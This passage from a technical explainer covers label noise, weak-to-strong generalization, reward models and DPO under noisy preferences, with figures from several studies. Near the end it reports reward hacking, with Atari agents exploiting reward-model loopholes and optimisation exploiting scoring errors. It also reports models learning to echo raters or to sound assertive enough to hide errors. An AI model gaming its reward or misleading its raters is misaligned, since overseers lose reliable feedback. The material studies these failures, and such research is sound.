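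Comparing w is the most useful, because w directly measures whether a model can learn the mistakes. Any model will sometimes repeat a rater's mistake by coincidence, so a third model, trained on random flips with the same class confusions, provides a baseline. If w is 50% for the real raters, 20% for the simulated ones and 15% for random flips, the simulation is barely more realistic than the flips, and its learning curves will overstate performance. With about 90 mislabelled items in the sample, a difference of less than about 15 points could be due to chance.

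Chong and colleagues compared losses using the Wasserstein distance, the average amount by which the losses in one group would have to shift to match those in the other. A small distance means that the model rates wrong labels as almost as likely as correct ones. On the tweets, the distance was 5.6 for uniform flips, 5.2 for flips that followed class confusions, 4.0 for randomly chosen dissenting labels, 3.4 for whole workers' dissenting labels and 2.3 for the crowd's majority. In a collection of film reviews, it was 2.7 for real mistakes that workers had confirmed and 5.0 for uniform flips.

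Sorting the 500 items by kind can also reveal systematic errors directly. A kind that makes up 2% of the data will appear about ten times. If the raters were wrong on all ten, chance is a very unlikely explanation at an overall noise rate of 18%. Six or seven errors would be weaker evidence, especially if the team has looked at dozens of kinds. In that case, the experts should label another 50 or so items of that kind, since the model will learn the wrong answer if the raters' true error rate there is above one half.

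## Using weaker models as stand-ins for weaker raters

A model can also stand in for a rater who knows less than the model being trained. An experimenter trains a small model (the weak supervisor), has it label some data, and then trains a larger model (the student) on those labels. The experimenter also has the true labels, so they can easily see which of the supervisor's mistakes the student learns.

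Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI developed this method in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They wanted to know how people could supervise models more capable than themselves, but the same question arises whenever raters understand a task less well than the model could.

### The set-up and the performance gap recovered

The experiment has five steps:

1. Split a correctly labelled dataset in half, and fine-tune (train further) a small pretrained model on the first half. This is the weak supervisor.
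2. Have the supervisor label the second half.
3. Fine-tune a larger pretrained model, the student, on the supervisor's labels.
4. Fine-tune another copy of the larger model on true labels. Its accuracy is the ceiling.
5. Test all three models against true labels.

The performance gap recovered (PGR) shows where the student ends up between the supervisor and the ceiling:

PGR = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (ceiling − supervisor's accuracy)

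A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it does as well as if it had trained on true labels. PGR is negative if the student does worse than the supervisor.

In one experiment, the supervisor was AlexNet, an image network from 2012 that classified 56.6% of ImageNet photographs correctly. The student was a simple classifier that used the features of a newer network. It reached 74.9% accuracy when trained on true labels and 64.2% when trained on AlexNet's labels, so its PGR was (64.2 − 56.6)/(74.9 − 56.6), or about 42%. A student built on a different network had a higher PGR of 58%, but it reached only 60.7% accuracy with AlexNet's labels because it reached only 63.7% even with true labels. Accuracy is therefore a better basis than PGR for choosing between models.

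PGR is also unreliable when the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling is small. If they are two points apart, an error of one point in the student's measured accuracy changes PGR by 50 percentage points. However, uniform random label errors in a two-class test set don't bias PGR, because they shrink both gaps in the formula by the same factor.

The main experiments used language models built like GPT-4. The largest used about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. The table shows PGR when students simply trained on the weak labels.

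| Task | What the student predicts | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets | One of two classes | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often above 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | The best next move | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, but sometimes above 40% when the student was only slightly larger |
| Reward modelling | Which of two chatbot answers a person preferred | Usually about 10%, and almost never above 20% |

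### Overfitting within a single epoch

The training curves from 2023 show students learning their supervisors' mistakes surprisingly early. On the reward-modelling task, students trained on each comparison only once, for a single epoch. True accuracy typically rose throughout for students only slightly larger than their supervisors, but for much larger students it often rose at first and then fell well before the epoch ended.

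This fall happened because the students were learning patterns in the supervisor's mistakes that also applied to new items. Memorising individual labels can't explain it, because no comparison had come up twice. Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited data, a student that simply fits the weak labels should imitate the supervisor perfectly, giving a PGR of zero. If the errors were random, unlimited data would instead push the PGR towards one.

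On the language tasks, where training lasted up to two epochs, stopping when accuracy against the true labels peaked gave a PGR about 15 points higher than training to the end, and about 10 points higher than stopping when accuracy against held-out weak labels peaked. On reward modelling, stopping at the best point gained about 5 points.

This stopping rule can't be used in practice, because it needs the true labels that the weak supervisor is meant to replace. Held-out labels from the same supervisor can't substitute for the true labels, because they contain the same predictable mistakes. The reported gains may also be slightly too high, because picking the best of many noisy measurements partly selects for luck.

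If a team's experts can still judge the items, they can label a small validation set. The rule fails completely only when nobody can reliably tell which answers are right.

### How many of the supervisor's mistakes the student copies

Burns and colleagues also measured how often students and supervisors gave the same answer to test items. A perfect student would agree with its supervisor as often as the supervisor was right. Actual agreement was often noticeably higher, so the students must have copied some of their supervisors' mistakes.

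The formula from the film-review example shows how many. If e is the supervisor's error rate and w is the share of its mistakes that the student repeats, then for two classes it becomes

agreement − student's true accuracy = e(2w − 1)

Suppose the supervisor is wrong on 30% of items, and the student agrees with it on 80% and is right on 74%. The difference between agreement and accuracy is 0.06, so w, the share of the supervisor's mistakes that the student repeats, is 60%. If agreement is higher than the student's accuracy, the student repeats more than half of the supervisor's mistakes.

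Larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller students did. This was unexpected, because all the students were trained to fit the weak labels and the larger ones had more capacity to do so. Burns and colleagues suggest that the errors of smaller models may be hard for pretrained models to fit, at least when there is little fine-tuning data.

Longer training can remove a student model's advantage over its weaker supervisor. In *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 and Pythia models to pick the less harmful of two answers. The supervisors learned from 4,000 comparisons, then labelled another 4,000 to train the students. With more epochs, the students' accuracy fell towards that of their supervisors. GPT-2-XL, the largest GPT-2 student, fell below the 90.95% accuracy of its supervisor, GPT-2-Base,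 the smallest model in the family.

This experiment left little room for improvement because about 91% of the supervisor's labels were already correct. The students also trained on the same labels repeatedly, so they may have memorised individual errors as well as learning the supervisor's general labelling patterns. The result is still a reason not to train a large model for many epochs on weak labels.

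Yao and colleagues also prove that the student's error can differ from the supervisor's by at most a constant times the square root of the disagreement between the two models. They measure both error and disagreement with KL divergence, which compares predicted probabilities. Ordinary training reduces this disagreement, so it limits how much better than its supervisor the student can become.

### The confidence loss

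Burns and colleagues' most successful method for the language tasks encourages the student to trust its own answers. Instead of training towards the weak label alone, the student trains towards a mixture:

target = (1 − α) × weak label + α × student's own answer, rounded to 0 or 1

The weight on the student's own rounded prediction, α, starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. Suppose the supervisor gives a 70% probability that an answer is correct, while the student gives 20%. Ordinary training would pull the student towards 70%. With α at 0.75 and the student's 20% rounded to zero, the target is 0.25 × 70% + 0.75 × 0%, or 17.5%, so the student moves slightly further from its supervisor.

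With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The students agreed with their supervisors less, mainly because they copied fewer of their mistakes. Overfitting also did less damage. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, using true labels instead of weak ones to decide when to stop training gained about 15 points of PGR with ordinary training, but only about 5 with the confidence loss.

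The method did slightly worse than ordinary training for smaller students. It also requires knowing how common each class is, because it sets the rounding threshold so that the right share of each batch counts as positive. Because it reinforces the student's existing predictions, it could make the student less accurate on a task where those predictions are mostly wrong.

Several standard remedies for noisy labels did not help, including a noise-resistant loss and stronger regularisation. Training only on the labels the supervisor was most confident about helped when the weak labels were about 60% accurate, but not when they were 70–80% accurate. On chess puzzles, training a series of increasingly large models, each labelling data for the next, worked better than training the largest model directly on the smallest model's labels.

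A student can also learn more from weak labels than its answers show. On a subset of the language tasks, a linear classifier trained with true labels on the large model's internal features reached 72% accuracy. When the researchers first fine-tuned the model on weak labels, the same kind of classifier reached 78%. Fine-tuning the whole model on true labels gave 82%. The weak labels therefore made the true answers easier to extract, so a team with some trusted labels could try saving them for training the classifier.

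### Errors that are easy or hard to imitate

To find out how much the type of error matters, Burns and colleagues built supervisors that were equally accurate but made different mistakes. One test used science questions and a fixed set of features from a language model. The supervisors were linear classifiers that used only some of these features. The students used more of them, so a student could reproduce its supervisor exactly. The supervisors trained on 10,000 questions and labelled another 13,000.

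The students barely improved on these supervisors and agreed with them much more often than the supervisors were right. When the researchers replaced the supervisors' mistakes with the same number of random flips, the students became much more accurate than their labels.

They then combined the two kinds of error by randomly flipping some of the labels from a supervisor that saw 300 features. The student recovered roughly the supervisor's accuracy before the flips. Training had removed most of the random errors but left the predictable ones.

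In another test, on the language datasets, the researchers flipped the labels of the longest, shortest or random inputs to match the error rate of a real weak supervisor. They also tried flipping the labels that the ceiling model found hardest or easiest. PGR varied widely between these versions. Students learned the errors on the longest inputs much faster than a real supervisor's errors, but with random errors they often kept improving throughout training.

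In the most extreme test, the researchers added a sentence to every question stating the supervisor's answer, so the student could copy it. Average PGR fell from about 20% to 0.2% with ordinary training, and from about 80% to 4.6% with the confidence loss.

### When a student can correct its teacher

A weak supervisor always gives the same wrong label to the same item, so its errors aren't random. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) explains how a student can correct such errors using each item's neighbours, such as paraphrases of a sentence. Suppose the supervisor mislabels a film review but labels most of its paraphrases correctly. If the student treats the review and its paraphrases alike, it can't copy the mistake without also getting the paraphrases wrong, which would increase its training loss.

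How well this works depends on how closely the correctly labelled and mislabelled items are connected. Lang and colleagues measure the connection with a number c. If a large enough group makes up some fraction of the correctly labelled items, its neighbours must make up at least c times that fraction of the mislabelled items. If c is 0.85 and the student always gives neighbours the same label, a student that is right on 90% of the correctly labelled items must also be right on at least 76% of the mislabelled ones.

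Under further conditions, the student's true error for a given class is then at most

D + α(1 − 1.5c)

where D is how often the student disagrees with the supervisor, and α is now the supervisor's error rate. Without any information about neighbours, the bound would be D + α.

Lang and colleagues tested this on film reviews, using a very crude supervisor. It labelled a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", negative if less often, and otherwise gave no label. The student was a linear classifier that used features from a pretrained language model. The table shows the student's highest error in five runs.

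| Reviews labelled by the rule | Supervisor's error | Estimated c | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 11% | 0.85 | 4% |
| Positive | 33% | 0.50 | 35% |

The student corrected most of the rule's mistakes on negative reviews but did slightly worse than the rule on positive ones, so any check for this effect should look at each class separately. On reviews the rule had left unlabelled, the student misclassified 16% of the negative ones and 29% of the positive ones, which is much better than guessing.

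The result also depends on the student's features. A student that only counted words could reproduce the rule exactly by relying only on "incredible" and "horrible".

A student can sometimes learn even from a supervisor that is barely better than chance. *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (Wu and Sahai, 2024) analyses linear classifiers in which the supervisor's accuracy approaches 50% as the problem grows. The student can represent everything the supervisor can, but its features give more weight to the direction that determines the true label.

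They prove that there are two phases, depending on the number of weak labels. With too few, the student's accuracy also approaches 50%. Above a threshold, it approaches 100%. The student's accuracy is

½ + arctan(λ)/π

where λ is the strength of the true signal in the student's output relative to everything else. Accuracy is about 53% when λ is 0.1, 75% when it is 1, and 97% when it is 10.

This doesn't contradict the information limit, because the weak labels still favour the true answer very slightly. The two phases describe what happens as the problem becomes very large, but in simulations with a supervisor trained on 50 examples, the student's accuracy rose gradually with the number of weak labels.

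Adding weak labels won't help indefinitely. The theorem sets an upper limit on their number, and Wu and Sahai expect a student trained in the usual way to imitate its supervisor once there are far more labels than features. They also expect an imitation phase in a more complicated version of their model, but haven't proved it.

### Why the most accurate supervisor may not be the best

The theory also implies that two equally accurate supervisors can be worth very different amounts to the same student. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, study students that predict numbers and whose outputs depend linearly on their training labels. In the simplest case, such a student inherits the errors that its features can represent and filters out the rest. Measured in squared error,

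supervisor's error = inherited part + filtered part

student's error = error when trained on true labels + inherited part

In one of their examples, the supervisor's error is 5 in two cases, but the student's error is 3 in the first and 6 in the second. These figures would arise if the student had an error of 2 with true labels and inherited 1 unit of the supervisor's error in the first case and 4 in the second. The student does better than its supervisor only if the part of the supervisor's error it doesn't inherit is larger than the error it would have made with true labels.

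Comparing the raters with each other can't show which errors the student will inherit. Li and Cai construct two situations that can be distinguished only with trusted labels, because the supervisors' labels and the students trained on them are identical in both, but the true answers differ. For one supervisor, the student's error is 1 unit higher than the supervisor's in the first situation and 3 units lower in the second.

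The exact results don't cover fine-tuned language models, whose outputs don't depend linearly on their labels. But Li and Cai cite 2025 experiments by Goel and colleagues in which a student's gains depended both on the supervisor's accuracy and on how well the supervisor complemented the student. So before choosing between groups of raters, it is worth training the intended model on a sample of each group's labels and comparing the results on trusted labels.

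### Will models learn people's predictable mistakes?

One view is that a capable model will learn to reproduce raters' predictable mistakes, because training rewards it for doing so. Burns and colleagues cite earlier work by Christiano and colleagues, who worried that a model might learn to say what a person would say instead of what is true. The science-question test and the fall in accuracy within a single epoch support this view. So does the earlier experiment on labelling words in tweets, where a language model repeated between 48% and 68% of a crowd's mistakes on words it had not trained on.

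The opposing view is that strong models resist such mistakes because they already understand the task well. In Burns and colleagues' experiments, students usually did better than their supervisors, and larger students copied fewer errors. When trained with the confidence loss, the largest student recovered most of the gap even with the smallest supervisor, although that supervisor's mistakes were not random.

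Burns and colleagues warn that this resistance may not carry over to human raters. Their student models had not been trained to predict the mistakes of small language models, but future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say. A larger model might then copy more of its raters' mistakes, reversing the trend seen in 2023.

The same warning supports the first view, but it doesn't show that a model will copy every predictable mistake. Writing the supervisor's answer into each question makes imitation far easier than ordinary rating data does. Even then, the confidence loss improved results somewhat on several tasks. The model trained on the crowd's labels also left at least 32% of the mistakes uncopied. A model that can predict a rater's mistake won't necessarily repeat it, though ordinary training on that rater's labels rewards it for doing so.

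Another reason for caution is that the language models had probably seen many of the tasks, or something close to them, in pretraining, which may have made the correct answers unusually easy to bring out. The ImageNet experiment avoids this problem because the student's features came from a network that had never trained on class labels. Its PGR of 42–58% suggests that students can improve on their supervisors without having seen the task in pretraining, although the errors in the labels were AlexNet's rather than a person's.

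A model is likely to learn some of its raters' predictable mistakes, and experiments with weak models as supervisors probably understate how many. The largest student in these experiments was the 2023 version of GPT-4, so they can't show whether newer models copy people more readily.

A team can test this directly by training models of several sizes on the same human labels. At several points in training, the team then measures the share of the raters' mistakes that each model repeats on expert-checked items it hasn't trained on. If this share rises with model size, moving to a larger model won't fix the raters' mistakes. Burns and colleagues suggest a more demanding version, with third-grade children supervising the strongest available models.

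## Preference labels and reward models trained on them

The 50% information limit and the noise factor also apply to preference labels, but developers then use the reward model trained on these labels to search for high-scoring answers. Even if the reward model ranks most pairs correctly, this search can pick bad answers if the model gives a few of them very high scores.

### The Bradley-Terry model

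Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking competitors from the results of their matches. It gives each answer a score r and assumes that a rater prefers answer A to answer B with probability

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

When two responses have equal scores, the reward model gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. A response that leads by 1 point has a 73% chance, one that leads by 2.2 points has a 90% chance, and one that leads by 4.6 points has a 99% chance. These chances depend only on the difference between the two scores, so adding the same number to every score doesn't change them. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible.

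*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) explains what the Bradley-Terry formula assumes about raters. Every answer has a fixed true score, each rater adds a personal bias to it, and the rater picks the answer with the higher total. The formula follows if the difference between a rater's biases for the two answers has a logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped. Raters will therefore sometimes disagree even when the model is correct.

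They also point out that each answer gets little data. One public ranking of 130 chatbots used more than 1.7 million comparisons, while an answer in a typical preference dataset appears in only one. A reward model therefore can't estimate each answer's score separately and has to learn which features preferred answers tend to have.

### What random flips do to the scores

Suppose a share p of careful raters would prefer answer A, and labelling errors then flip each label with probability e. The share of labels that favour A becomes

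p′ = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = ½ + (1 − 2e)(p − ½)

Below the information limit, p′ is on the same side of one half as p, so with enough data the ranking survives.

The sizes of the score differences do not. A reward model that fits the noisy labels perfectly learns a difference of log(p′/(1 − p′)), as follows from a lemma by Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*. Even if every careful rater would prefer A, p′ is only 1 − e, so the learned difference can't exceed

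log((1 − e)/e)

| Careful raters who prefer the better answer | Score difference without flips | With 10% flips | With 25% flips | With 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.52 | 0.85 | 0.32 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 2.11 | 1.07 | 0.40 |
| 100% | No limit | 2.20 | 1.10 | 0.41 |

Flipped labels shrink large reward differences more than small ones. Without flips, a response that 99% of raters prefer to a rival scores 2.4 points higher than one that 90% prefer to the same rival. With 25% of labels flipped, it scores only 0.22 points higher.

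The cap applies to a single pair fitted alone. Suppose everyone would rank three answers A, B, C in that order, and 25% of the labels are flipped. Fitted alone, each pair would get a reward difference of 1.1. But if A leads B by 1.1 and B leads C by 1.1, A leads C by 2.2, and the model predicts that C beats A 10% of the time, when the actual rate is 25%. If all three pairs are equally common, the best overall fit puts neighbours 0.76 apart and A and C 1.51 apart. Random flips violate the model's assumption that raters make almost no mistakes when two answers differ greatly.

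### Reward models that keep most of their accuracy

Shen and colleagues randomly flipped a share of the labels in four public preference datasets and used the data to train four kinds of reward model, with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. They concluded that performance was unaffected until 30–40% of the labels were flipped, on each dataset's own evaluation set and on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models.

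Their figures with 30% of labels flipped show more damage than "unaffected" suggests. Thirteen of the 16 combinations of model and dataset kept more than 90% of their peak accuracy, but the worst kept only 78.9%. Guessing gives 50% accuracy on pairs, so these percentages understate how much of the improvement over guessing is lost. If peak accuracy were 70%, a model that kept 95% of it would score 66.5% and lose about a sixth of that improvement. A model that kept 78.9% would score about 55% and lose about three-quarters.

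The flips were also added to whatever errors the datasets already contained, which makes the robustness more impressive. If 16% of the original labels were wrong, flipping 30% of all labels at random would bring the noise rate to 36%.

As more labels were flipped, the models became less confident, and the predicted probability that the better answer would win moved towards 50%. The formula above predicts this, since with 30% flips no probability should exceed 70%. Accuracy doesn't reflect the change, because a pair counts as correct whether the better answer leads by 3 points or by 0.03. On one dataset, the gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.183 to 0.086, because the model had been overconfident.

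### Overoptimisation at 25% flips

Overoptimisation is the stage at which a reward model's score keeps rising while true quality falls. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) found that label noise could cause it at a level that would barely have shown in pairwise accuracy.

They built a simulator for testing training methods cheaply. A language model with 7 billion parameters, already fine-tuned on 10,000 worked examples, wrote pairs of answers to 10,000 other instructions. Thirteen simulated raters, which were larger language models with different prompts, picked the better answer in each pair, and the researchers flipped 25% of the choices at random. They trained a reward model on the result and used it in three main ways:

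- Best-of-n sampling generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score.
- Expert iteration fine-tunes the language model on answers picked by best-of-n.
- Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning method, adjusts the language model step by step towards higher scores, with a penalty for moving too far from where it started.

They measured quality by win rate, the share of test instructions on which a judge preferred the model's answer to one from Davinci003, an earlier OpenAI model. For comparison, they ran the main methods again with labels and judgements from crowd workers.

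With both the workers' labels and the noisy simulated labels, the win rate rose with the reward model's score up to a point and then fell. With labels from a single GPT-4 prompt, which were much more consistent, the win rate did not fall. A developer who tested only on the GPT-4 labels would have concluded that optimisation could safely go on for much longer. Best-of-n worked best with around 16 samples, although up to 1,024 were tried. PPO peaked after 40 to 80 of its 390 steps.

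When each factor was tested separately, flipped labels caused most of the overoptimisation, even with a single simulated rater. Thirteen raters without flipped labels produced none. Among reward models trained with 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35% of labels flipped, overoptimisation first appeared at 25% and grew roughly in line with the rate.

This result doesn't establish 25% as a general threshold, because the test covered only four flip rates, one dataset size and one optimisation method, with simulated raters. Those raters also disagreed with each other before any labels were flipped. A single label differed from the majority of three others 26% of the time without flips and 43% with them, compared with 35% for the crowd workers and 10% for GPT-4. The training labels were therefore noisier than the 25% flip rate alone would have made them.

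In comparisons judged by people, the model won 44% of the time before PPO and 43% after PPO on the noisy simulated labels, so training on those labels did not improve its win rate. The model won 50% after PPO on the single GPT-4 prompt's labels and 55% after PPO on the crowd workers' labels.

### Why pairwise accuracy can miss the damage

The two studies measured different things, so their results don't contradict each other. Pairwise accuracy describes how well the reward model does on typical pairs, while optimisation depends on the answers with the highest scores, which may be so rare that they hardly affect average accuracy.

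Suppose one answer in 200 is of a bad kind that the reward model mistakenly scores above everything else, such as a long list that never addresses the question. Only about 1% of random pairs contain exactly one such answer, so these mistakes lower pairwise accuracy by at most a percentage point. Best-of-16 sampling picks a bad answer 8% of the time, since that is how often 16 samples include at least one. With best-of-1,024, the rate rises to more than 99%.

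The cap on score differences can't be the whole explanation. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so it would pick the same answer if the differences shrank and the order stayed the same. Some answers must also be in the wrong order.

Random flips can cause this where labels are scarce. A rare kind of bad answer might appear in only five training comparisons and deserve to lose all of them. With 10% flips, the chance that it will be labelled the winner in most of the five is less than 1%. The chance rises to 4% with 17.5% flips and 10% with 25% flips. If the data contains 100 such kinds, a model that learns each one from its own five labels will wrongly favour about one of them at 10% flips and about ten at 25%. Although the label errors were random, the model's errors now depend on a feature of the answer, which optimisation can exploit.

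This also suggests why dataset size matters. AlpacaFarm had 10,000 comparisons, while Shen and colleagues used datasets of 30,000 to 200,000. At 25% noise the noise factor is 4, so AlpacaFarm's labels were roughly as informative as 2,500 clean ones.

A team can measure the effect directly by plotting true quality against the amount of optimisation. For instance, it can use the reward model to pick the best of 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 answers, then have trusted raters compare each pick with a fixed baseline answer. With 400 comparisons at each point, the standard error of the win rate is at most 2.5 percentage points. The team should stop optimising where the win rate stops rising, even if the reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs is high.

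### An early warning from Atari games

Similar problems had appeared several years earlier in reinforcement learning. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, trained agents to play nine video games without access to the score. Raters compared pairs of 1.7-second clips, and a reward model learned from up to 6,800 comparisons per game. In most runs the rater was a program that used the true score, so the researchers could add errors at different rates.

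The human raters made mistakes on 5–10% of comparisons. In the injected-noise runs, errors at that rate made little difference in most games but did serious harm in Montezuma's Revenge. Points are rare in that game, so most pairs of clips contain none and few comparisons teach the model anything, which probably makes a wrong label among those few matter more.

The training method assumed that raters answered at random 10% of the time, which amounts to a 5% noise rate, and so replaced the Bradley-Terry probability P with 0.9P + 0.05. The finding that 5–10% noise is usually harmless therefore comes from a method designed to tolerate noise.

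Ibarz and colleagues also trained new agents against finished reward models. In Montezuma's Revenge and two other games, the agents found loopholes, and the predicted reward rose while the true score collapsed. When raters kept labelling clips of the agent's latest behaviour during training, the researchers saw only temporary drops, especially when labels were noisy. New comparisons of optimised outputs can therefore correct mistakes left in the reward model by the original labels.

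### When errors fall on close comparisons

Uniform flips are a good imitation of careless clicks. Other mistakes happen because two answers are nearly as good as each other. Sun and colleagues simulate this by making the chance of a correct label depend on the difference in quality d:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−kd))

Here k is the raters' ability, with k = 0 meaning they guess and larger values bringing them closer to perfect accuracy. The formula has the same form as Bradley-Terry, so a reward model with enough data learns a difference of kd. Less able raters shrink all the learned differences by the same proportion, without capping them. In principle, a 30% error rate of this kind does less harm than 30% uniform flips, which affect obvious comparisons as often as close ones.

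Sun and colleagues trained each reward model on 40,000 comparisons, varied the label error rate from 5% to 38%, and used existing reward models to determine the correct labels. They judged each new reward model by using it to choose the best of 500 answers, which is a much harder test than pairwise accuracy. Bradley-Terry models did best when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. At higher error rates, less quality was lost with a simpler method that ignores the pairing and trains an ordinary classifier to predict whether each answer won or lost.

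The error rate in this setting depends on the answers as well as the raters. In one example where answer quality follows a bell curve, doubling k raises the share of correct labels from about 67% to 78%, and doubling the spread of quality has the same effect. A team with inexpert raters can therefore reduce errors by showing them pairs that differ more in quality. In one test, reward models trained on pairs of the two middle-ranked answers out of ten often failed to improve on the base model at all.

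### Direct preference optimisation under noise

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. It defines an answer's score as

score = β × log(probability under the current model / probability under the starting model)

and fits these scores to the comparisons with the Bradley-Terry formula. The setting β controls how far the model can move for a given difference in score.

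The cap also applies here, but it still permits large changes. At a common setting of β = 0.1, the odds of the better answer against the worse one can grow up to 59,000-fold when 25% of labels are flipped, and up to 58-fold when 40% are flipped. A short training run may never reach either limit.

In *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 20,000 comparisons from each of two datasets, Anthropic HH and UltraFeedback, after flipping up to 40% of the labels. GPT-4o-mini judged whether the model's answers were more helpful than reference answers. The table shows win rates for ordinary DPO and two methods designed for noisy labels.

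| Dataset and method | No flips | 20% flips | 30% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH, DPO | 84.5% | 81.8% | 81.5% | 79.6% |
| Anthropic HH, rDPO | 84.4% | 81.6% | 81.0% | 79.7% |
| Anthropic HH, sigmoid loss | 85.8% | 84.4% | 83.9% | 82.1% |
| UltraFeedback, DPO | 60.3% | 58.3% | 57.0% | 55.5% |
| UltraFeedback, rDPO | 60.4% | 58.1% | 56.6% | 55.2% |
| UltraFeedback, sigmoid loss | 63.3% | 63.5% | 62.8% | 60.7% |

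At 40% flips, the noise factor makes 20,000 labels worth only 800 clean ones, yet the win rate fell by only about five points. This small fall may hide a larger loss of DPO's benefit, because the comparison doesn't include the model before DPO. That model had already trained on the preferred answers, so it may have won many of these comparisons anyway. If it would have won 78% on Anthropic HH, for example, 40% flips removed three-quarters of DPO's benefit.

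Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, provide a theory for DPO and related methods. They prove that a model's ranking errors on new comparisons stay close to zero as long as the flip rate is below

½ − C × √(log N / N)

where N is the number of comparisons. The constant C is smaller when the two kinds of example in the data are more tightly clustered. Apart from the slowly growing logarithm, this is the inverse-square rule that Angluin and Laird found for ordinary classification.

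The theorem covers a simplified case in which examples form two clusters in the model's internal features, the preferred response is one of two single tokens, and training stops after a limited number of steps. On a set of short statements about personality and beliefs, the features of a Llama model roughly fit the two-cluster assumption. The theorem is about how well the model ranks pairs of responses, so it doesn't guarantee that the model will write good answers.

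### How far corrected losses help

rDPO reweights the loss so that, on average, it equals the loss on clean labels. This requires knowing the noise rate, but even when Nishimori and colleagues supplied the exact value, rDPO did no better than ordinary DPO. One likely reason is that ordinary training already favours the right ranking when labels are flipped at random, so correcting the sizes of the differences between responses adds little. With a limited number of labels, some rankings are still wrong, and reweighting can't supply the evidence needed to correct them.

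Their own approach replaces the loss function. If z is the score lead of the answer that the label favours, a symmetric loss is one where loss(z) + loss(−z) is always the same constant K. With a flip rate of e,

average loss on noisy labels = (1 − 2e) × average loss on clean labels + eK

With a symmetric loss such as the sigmoid loss, the average loss on noisy labels rises and falls with the average loss on clean labels, so whichever model is best on one is best on the other. The usual logistic loss lacks this property. As the model becomes more confident against a label, the logistic loss keeps growing while the sigmoid loss levels off, so under the logistic loss a flipped label on an obvious comparison has an especially large effect on training.

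In the table, the sigmoid loss beats DPO by 2.5 points on Anthropic HH and 5.2 points on UltraFeedback with 40% of labels flipped. But it leads by 1.3 and 3.0 points with no flips, so at most about half of its advantage comes from resisting the injected noise. The rest may reflect errors already in the data or a generally better setting for this model. The researchers repeated the sampling of answers ten times for each figure, which doesn't capture variation between training runs.

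The sigmoid loss had a larger advantage over the logistic loss in a test where a network compared photographs of handwritten digits. With the logistic loss, accuracy fell from 89.8% with no labels flipped to 73.9% with 20% flipped and 58.3% with 40% flipped. With the sigmoid loss, it fell from 91.2% to 85.6% and 68.8%. This network started from scratch and went through its 10,000 pairs 100 times, so it had far more opportunity to memorise them than a language model that sees each comparison once.

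Wang and colleagues correct the probability instead of the loss. Their formula for reward models is equivalent to replacing P with (1 − 2e)P + e. At e = 5% this is 0.9P + 0.05, the same allowance for errors that the Atari researchers made in 2018. Wang and colleagues extend the correction to DPO and show that it helps because a label has almost no influence on training when the model gives it a very low probability. They report better results than earlier methods on several datasets.

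The true noise rate is unknown, so the method treats its estimate, e, as a setting to tune. Setting e too high is proven to do no harm if every comparison has an answer that all careful raters would choose. When careful raters disagree, it can distort the scores. For example, if 70% of them prefer A and there are no errors, the right score difference is 0.85. A model trained on the assumption of 20% errors learns 1.61, because the correction counts some of the real disagreement as error.

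All these corrections also assume that errors are unrelated to the content of the answers. Nishimori and colleagues cite a rater who always prefers GPT-4's answers to an older model's as an example of one-sided noise. Their guarantee requires error rates below one half, but this rater is wrong every time the older model's answer is better. They acknowledge that real errors are more common when the answers are similar, a pattern their analysis doesn't cover.

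### Raters' systematic errors

A reward model learns to give higher scores to answers with any feature that raters consistently favour. In AlpacaFarm, crowd workers preferred the longer answer 62% of the time and the answer with a list 69% of the time. If lists alone caused the 69% preference, adding one would raise an answer's score by 0.8 points. When 25% of labels are flipped at random, a clearly better answer can score at most 1.1 points higher than a worse one, so adding a list would count for nearly as much as being clearly better.

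A preference for longer answers and lists isn't necessarily a mistake, because they are often more useful, but optimisation exaggerates it. The average answer had 278 characters before training on preferences, 570 with best-of-16, and even more after PPO.

The Atari raters made a clearer mistake by trying to teach the agent. In Pong and Breakout they rewarded hitting the ball more than scoring, and the reward models trained on their labels sometimes made it worthwhile for the agent to miss the ball and get an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge they penalised deaths, which the game's score does not, and the agent became passive. Random labelling errors at the measured rates explain only part of the poor results with human labels in that game.

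Confident language misleads raters too. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had language models write answers that varied in assertiveness and complexity, and asked crowd workers to mark the errors. The workers missed some of the factual errors in assertive answers. Factual accuracy also counted too little in overall preference scores. The researchers found preliminary evidence that training on human feedback makes a model's answers more assertive, as expected if raters reward assertiveness.

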